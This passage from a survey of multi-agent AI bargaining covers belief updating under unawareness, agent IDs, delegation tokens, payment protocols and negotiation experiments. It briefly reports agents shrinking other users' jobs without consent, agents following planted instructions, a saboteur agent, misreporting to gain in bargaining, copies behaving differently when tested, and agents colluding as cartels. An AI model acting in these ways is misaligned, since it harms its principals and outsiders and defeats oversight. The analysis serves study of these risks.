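A flexible seller is still 1.5 times as likely as a firm one. The rule does not provide a way to choose the 0.2 probability of theft, but once the agent has such a figure, it can start learning in the ordinary way. If 90 percent of thieves and 30 percent of honest sellers have no receipt, a missing receipt raises the probability of theft from 20 percent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent.

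*Unforeseen Evidence* points out that how an agent discovers a possibility can itself be evidence. Suppose the agent thinks of theft only because the seller's agent warns it about thieves, and firm sellers give such warnings twice as often as flexible ones, to justify their prices. The odds of flexible to firm should then change from 3:2 to 3:4. If theft still has probability 0.2, flexible gets about 0.34 and firm about 0.46.

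In a negotiation, the other side may choose what to reveal for its own benefit. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) therefore preserves the old ratios only among the types of counterparty that the newly informed player can't rule out. The agent first has to work out which types would have had a reason to tell it this, then keep the old ratios among those types.

### Suspecting that something is missing

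An agent can suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what, which theorists call awareness of unawareness. Karni and Vierø's first model did not include this suspicion, but they added it in 2017, according to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024).

Halpern and Rêgo represent a player's suspicion that there are moves it doesn't know about by adding a "virtual" move, with a guessed payoff, to the player's model of the game. They compare this to a chess program, which looks ahead a certain number of moves and then estimates how good the position is. A country that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon may be more willing to make peace. Someone who expects to learn of more options may put off a decision, and an agent might use the delay to consult its principal.

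The suspicion can also make it worthwhile to experiment. Schipper discusses a game in which two players have the same interests. The first player can end the game at once, for a payoff of 4 each, or make a move that seems to lead to 3 but would also let the partner use an option the first player has not thought of. Suppose the first player suspects, with probability 0.1, that such an option exists and guesses that it is worth 8. The expected payoff from experimenting is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so the first player should end the game if they play only once. But if the option exists, finding it adds 4 to every later round, an expected gain of 0.4 per round. Two more rounds are enough to make up for the expected loss of 0.5 from experimenting.

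Schipper leaves such planning across rounds to future work, and the guess of 8 has to come from outside the theory. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such guesses in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each situation it knows. When it reaches a situation it did not know existed, it starts with the average of its estimates for the known ones. If those are 4, 6 and 8, the new situation gets 6, and the agent then revises that estimate by ordinary trial and error.

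They prove a limit on the agent's total loss compared with the best possible policy. In the long run, this limit grows with the square root of the number of attempts. If the agent makes a hundred times as many attempts, the limit on its total loss is about ten times as high, and the limit on its average loss per attempt falls to about a tenth.

The proof requires each attempt to end after a fixed number of steps and the agent to return to the same starting point. It also requires unknown situations to be, with high probability, no better than the average known one. This last condition is meant to keep the agent's estimates from being too low, because the agent may avoid a situation it underrates and never learn better. If it overrates a situation, it will go there and correct the estimate. The environment also follows the same rules in every attempt, unlike a seller who notices how the agent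 behaves and adapts.

### When there is no next time

If a shopping agent loses $400 to a new kind of scam and avoids it in its next 199 purchases, the lesson has cost an average of $2 per purchase. An agent selling its principal's only house cannot spread the cost of a mistake this way.

Leike and colleagues describe the dilemma in situations where one wrong action can mean a permanent loss. A Bayesian agent avoids actions it thinks are dangerous, so it may never find out which of them are safe. An agent using Thompson sampling explores enough to find out, but an action it tries may cause the permanent loss. The theorem about Thompson sampling does not rule this out, because it compares the agent at each moment with the best it could do from then on. An agent that has permanently lost everything still meets this standard, since no strategy could do better from that point.

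An agent cannot learn even from a survivable error if it never finds out about it. When a stranger misuses an address, the principal is harmed, but the agent's records may show only a successful sale. Agents that run on the same model could pool their experience, so that when one makes a mistake, the others can avoid it. But if they all overlook the same risk, thousands of them may make the same irreversible deal before anyone complains.

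## Making players and terms known to each other

Agents that warn each other about a scam still can't recognise a thief who returns under another name. To stop thieves from doing this, someone has to change the market itself, such as by making names harder to fake. Other changes to the market settle the terms of a deal before bargaining starts, or let one side find out in advance how the other will act.

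### IDs for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation with one user, so two Muse agents working for different people would have different IDs. Each ID would consist of a unique identifier and information about the instance, such as past incidents and links to agents that created it or that it has created. If a scammer's agent started a hundred others to make phone calls, the police could follow these links back to the scammer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for an ID for each instance, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents did what.

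Suppose the seller's agent presents an ID. The buyer's agent can rely on it only if four conditions hold.

1. Nobody changed the ID on its way to the buyer's agent. The encryption that websites already use takes care of this.
2. The named issuer really issued it. The issuer can add a digital signature, which only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
3. The ID belongs to this agent, and nobody copied it from another one. This requires a secure link between the ID and the agent's messages.
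4. The issuer deserves trust. Cryptography can't establish this, and even an honest issuer can get its facts wrong.

The agent Ash, which accepted an impostor because of a display name, had nothing that met the third condition. But IDs for instances would not stop a bidder from posing as several, because one person can run a hundred instances, each with a valid ID. To prevent this, someone has to connect each agent to a person or company, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. The person's name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and reveal it only for legal action, or confirm only that some real person is responsible. An auctioneer would also need to learn whether the same person is behind two bidders.

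### Proof of a principal's permission

An agent's name alone does not establish that it may spend its principal's money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a principal could use signed digital tokens to prove that the agent has this authority.

1. The principal logs in to an identity provider, much as people now log in to other websites with a Google account. The provider issues a signed token about her.
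2. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token that describes it.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of these. It states what the agent may do and for how long, for example spend up to $500 on a used laptop this week.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the seller's side, which checks them with the provider.

The seller can no longer raise the limit to $700 by faking a message from the principal, because the seller cannot produce her signature. South and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce such limits, since a language model can misinterpret an instruction or follow a planted one. The limit then holds even if the agent has a false belief or a bad aim, but the agent can still spend up to that limit on a laptop that doesn't hold a charge.

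Existing systems fall short of this. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one service use a person's account at another, assumes that the person is there to consent and that permission passes in a single step. But agents act long after their principals have left and call on several services in one task. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that developers who use OAuth unchanged let agents reuse their users' tokens or give agents overly broad keys. A service then has trouble telling the agent's actions from the user's. No widely deployed token carries a verifiable record of who passed permission to whom.

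Payment protocols have gone further. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user can approve an "open" mandate containing her constraints and goals, which the agent later turns into a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase, or she can approve the final purchase herself. In both cases, those who verify the payment receive closed mandates, and the shopping agent gets a signed receipt. The receipt should help an agent that has lost track of whether it has paid. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves an agent's identity to merchants, while a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

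Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for communication between agents in 2025. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that operators can choose whether to sign these cards, and that whoever checks a signature still needs a policy on which signers to trust. AG2's *card signing*, documentation for a toolkit used to build agents, describes how a server can rewrite its card for each request and sign the new version. Two agents can therefore receive different cards from the same server, both with valid signatures.

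The law requires much less. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. With such a notice, the man who came for Robb's keyboard might have asked whether Robb himself had agreed to the visit. But the notice need not name the system or its principal, and the duty does not extend to informing other AI agents.

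### Credentials and aims

Mutual authentication doesn't reveal what an agent intends, although South and colleagues write that it lets agents trust each other's "intentions". The saboteur in the experiment by Sarker and colleagues kept the same name for 20 games and tried to wreck every one. An agent that obeys a planted instruction also keeps its valid credentials. A credential may still improve behaviour, because a victim who knows whom to sue can make cheating less profitable.

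An auditor could certify more than an agent's name, for instance that a person regularly reviews what the agent does. Chan and colleagues' paper on infrastructure gives a discouraging precedent in the company TrustARC, which sold privacy certificates to websites, often without doing any of the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This may be because sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a certificate.

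### Agreeing on the game before bargaining

Two honest agents with perfect credentials can still miss a worthwhile sale, as the laptop agents did when each wrongly expected a better offer from someone else. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes that bargainers first agree on a common model of their situation and then use it to reach a deal.

Suppose each agent correctly values the other side's alternative but overvalues its own. They report their models, average them and trade at the midpoint.

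| | What the seller could get elsewhere | What the buyer would pay elsewhere | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent | $480 | $500 | $490 |
| Buyer's agent | $350 | $400 | $375 |
| Average of the two | $415 | $450 | $432.50 |
| Truth | $350 | $500 | $425 |

A sale is possible under each agent's model, but no single price works under both. Averaging the models gives a price of $432.50, which is better for both sides than no deal. The seller's agent has to accept this price even though its own model still predicts $480 elsewhere. Accepting makes sense if the agent treats the other agent's report as evidence about the market, or if the principals committed their agents to the procedure beforehand.

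The procedure also rewards lying. If the seller's agent adds $20 to both of its figures, the price rises by $10, and the buyer's agent gains just as much by subtracting $20 from its own. Clifton proposes that an agent reject the common model if the other agent's report is too far from its own. Suppose the agents allow a gap of $140 between their midpoints. The gap is $115 when both report honestly, so either agent alone can exaggerate by $25 without causing a rejection, but if both do, the gap is $165 and the sale fails.

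At $432.50, the seller gains $82.50 over its true alternative. Adding $20 to its report would raise this to $92.50, so if an honest report is certain to succeed, lying raises the seller's expected gain only if the chance of rejection is below 10/92.50, or about 11 percent. But the seller's agent mistakenly believes it can get $480 elsewhere, so it expects to lose nothing from a rejection. The threat of rejection therefore deters only agents whose training or instructions reflect how such bargains really turn out. Clifton assumes this, since the developers in his model choose their agents' reporting rules by average results over many simulated bargains.

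Even then, some honest pairs will fail to agree, because a rule strict enough to discourage lying also rejects some sincere differences. Clifton notes it would be better if agents could verify parts of each other's models. For instance, a signed offer from another buyer would be much more convincing than a reported $480.

The method corrects disagreements about what is in the models, but if neither agent has thought of theft, their common model will not include it. If only one has, it may have good reason to keep quiet, like the café owner who noticed the roadworks. Clifton also sees ways the method could make things worse. The agents might agree on a model in which conflict is an equilibrium. Two nuclear powers that both underestimate the risk of a false alarm might agree to keep their missiles ready for immediate launch.

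### Rules that software can check

Once agents have agreed on how to bargain, software can check whether they follow the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, wrote message formats for this that run over A2A, a protocol more than 150 organisations have adopted. Each offer must give its turn number and a proposed split, and an acceptance must identify the offer it accepts. Nobody can move the deadline after the talks begin. A program between the agents sends back any message that breaks a rule. It delivers valid but suspicious messages with a warning, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the one it made before.

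A fixed format could prevent some of the confusion about when a deal is done. In one trial without one, an agent added the word "ACCEPT" to its own counter-proposal.

The main experiment used two Llama models, with 30 trials per model in each condition. Two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of its favourite, for a total of 400 points. An even split gives 300, or 75 percent of the best total. The table shows the average share of the best total in successful talks, with the standard deviation in brackets.

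| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed format | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The format helped the larger model find better trades, while the smaller one did little better than an even split. The checks barely changed the averages but made results more consistent. With so few trials, the evidence for greater consistency is convincing only for the smaller model. Every negotiation with a fixed format ended in agreement, but so did over 90 percent of the free conversations.

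In a second task, three agents bid in a second-price auction, where each does best to bid its true value. The item always went to the agent that valued it most, at 90. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With the smaller model, it did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The software could not correct these errors because a bid of 75 is a valid message whatever the bidder's true value. They were harmless because the next-highest value was only 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival bidding 85.

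A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. The rest of the framework is still a proposal. Albayaydh and Zhao want to offer their formats as an extension of A2A, but they have not tested two different models against each other or measured how much delay the checks add. They acknowledge that the software cannot detect manipulation within valid messages. A seller's agent could still invent a rival buyer in a correctly formatted offer.

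### Running a copy of the other side

A buyer's agent may be able to predict what a seller's agent will do without knowing its goals. If the buyer's agent has access to the seller's agent's model and instructions, it can run a copy and test offers on it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies when such a simulation helps both sides.

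In the paper's main example, a lender can give a borrower's AI agent $100,000, which the agent will use to make a profit of $40,000. The agent then either shares the profit equally or steals the loan. If it shares, the lender and the borrower gain $20,000 each. If it steals, the lender loses $100,000 and the borrower gains that amount. If the lender refuses to lend, both get nothing. Without simulation, the borrower would send an agent that steals, so the lender refuses.

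Now suppose the lender can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the agent will do this time. If she always trusted the agent without checking, the borrower would send a thief. In one equilibrium, she checks 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts the agent blindly, while the agent steals 2 percent of the time. The borrower gets 20 on average and the lender 17.6, so both do much better than without simulation.

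A simulation may be less informative if the agent chooses partly at random, as language models often do. The lender then learns only its mixed strategy, meaning the probability of each action. An agent that is honest with probability *c* gives her

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*),

which is zero when *c* is 100/120, or about 83 percent. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will lend to any agent that is at least this honest, because she can't get the $2,000 back. The borrower therefore has no reason to send a more honest one. She foresees that the simulation will never earn back its cost, so she doesn't buy it, and the only equilibrium is again no loan.

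The result changes if the lender can also trust the agent partially, without the agent knowing. Suppose partial trust gives each side 10 if the agent is honest, but if it steals, the lender loses 25 and the borrower gains 25. The agent must now be honest at least 88 percent of the time, because otherwise a lender who has simulated it will choose partial trust. In the resulting equilibrium, the lender gains about $3,400 on average and the borrower about $17,200. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the mixed strategy never helps if the agent can see, before it acts, how much the other side trusts it.

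Simulation does not require the lender to know the agent's aims, which is an advantage over credentials. But the borrower has to reveal how the agent works, and the simulated copy has to behave like the original, which it may not do if it suspects it is being tested.

### One agent for everyone

Another way to keep agents from misjudging each other is to use only one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something scarce. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

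| Task | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

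In a fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

These agents mostly knew of each other and could talk, so their failures had other causes. Many agents in the largest budget-sharing teams never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In some clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 failed to book these patients properly, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases.

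Direct messaging did not always help. Averaged over the clinic runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them. Both kinds of team could read shared notes about the patients. In the group bookings, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context window only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it committed. The rest of the time, the message was still unread.

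Paliskara and colleagues therefore reran failed group bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73 percent of the Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5 percent when they reran the same cases without the rule. Letting only a designated leader check out brought almost no gain. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings and about acting on what other callers said raised the Opus 5 teams to 95 percent, above the coordinator. So separate agents can do well, but the right remedy depends on the task.

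A coordinator also suits some groups better than others. Patients at one clinic share an interest in a sensible schedule. In the laptop sale, a single agent for both sides would know both limits, so it would never miss the deal. But each side would have to trust it to divide the gain fairly, which is harder if the company behind it takes a cut of the price.

### Privacy, exclusion and collusion

Identifying players to each other can also expose them to people who may misuse the information. An ID that appears in every transaction can reveal a lot about its user even without a name, much as cookies do on the web. Advertisers could try to influence the agents of particular customers, and attackers could pick out the agents most worth hijacking. Less anonymity can also discourage whistleblowers. South and colleagues suggest credentials that reveal only what a transaction requires, so a seller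 could learn that the buyer's agent may spend $400 without learning the buyer's name. These credentials protect the buyer less if the seller can match an ID across many purchases.

People who run an agent on their own computer may have no company to issue it an ID. If every shop required one, they would have to use a large provider's agent or do the shopping themselves. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs. They would focus on the settings where agents can do the most damage, such as large payments and contact with strangers, and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

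Recognition can also help agents cooperate against everyone else. In a later paper, Chan and colleagues warn that a group of agents may harm outsiders by cooperating successfully. Agents that colluded on prices in one market could use IDs to find each other in the next, and a member that undercut the cartel could not easily rejoin under a new name. A seller could also use simulation to check whether a rival is likely to keep to the agreed price. Regulators with access to the same IDs and transaction records can trace a cartel more easily, but customers who see only the price may have no reason to complain.
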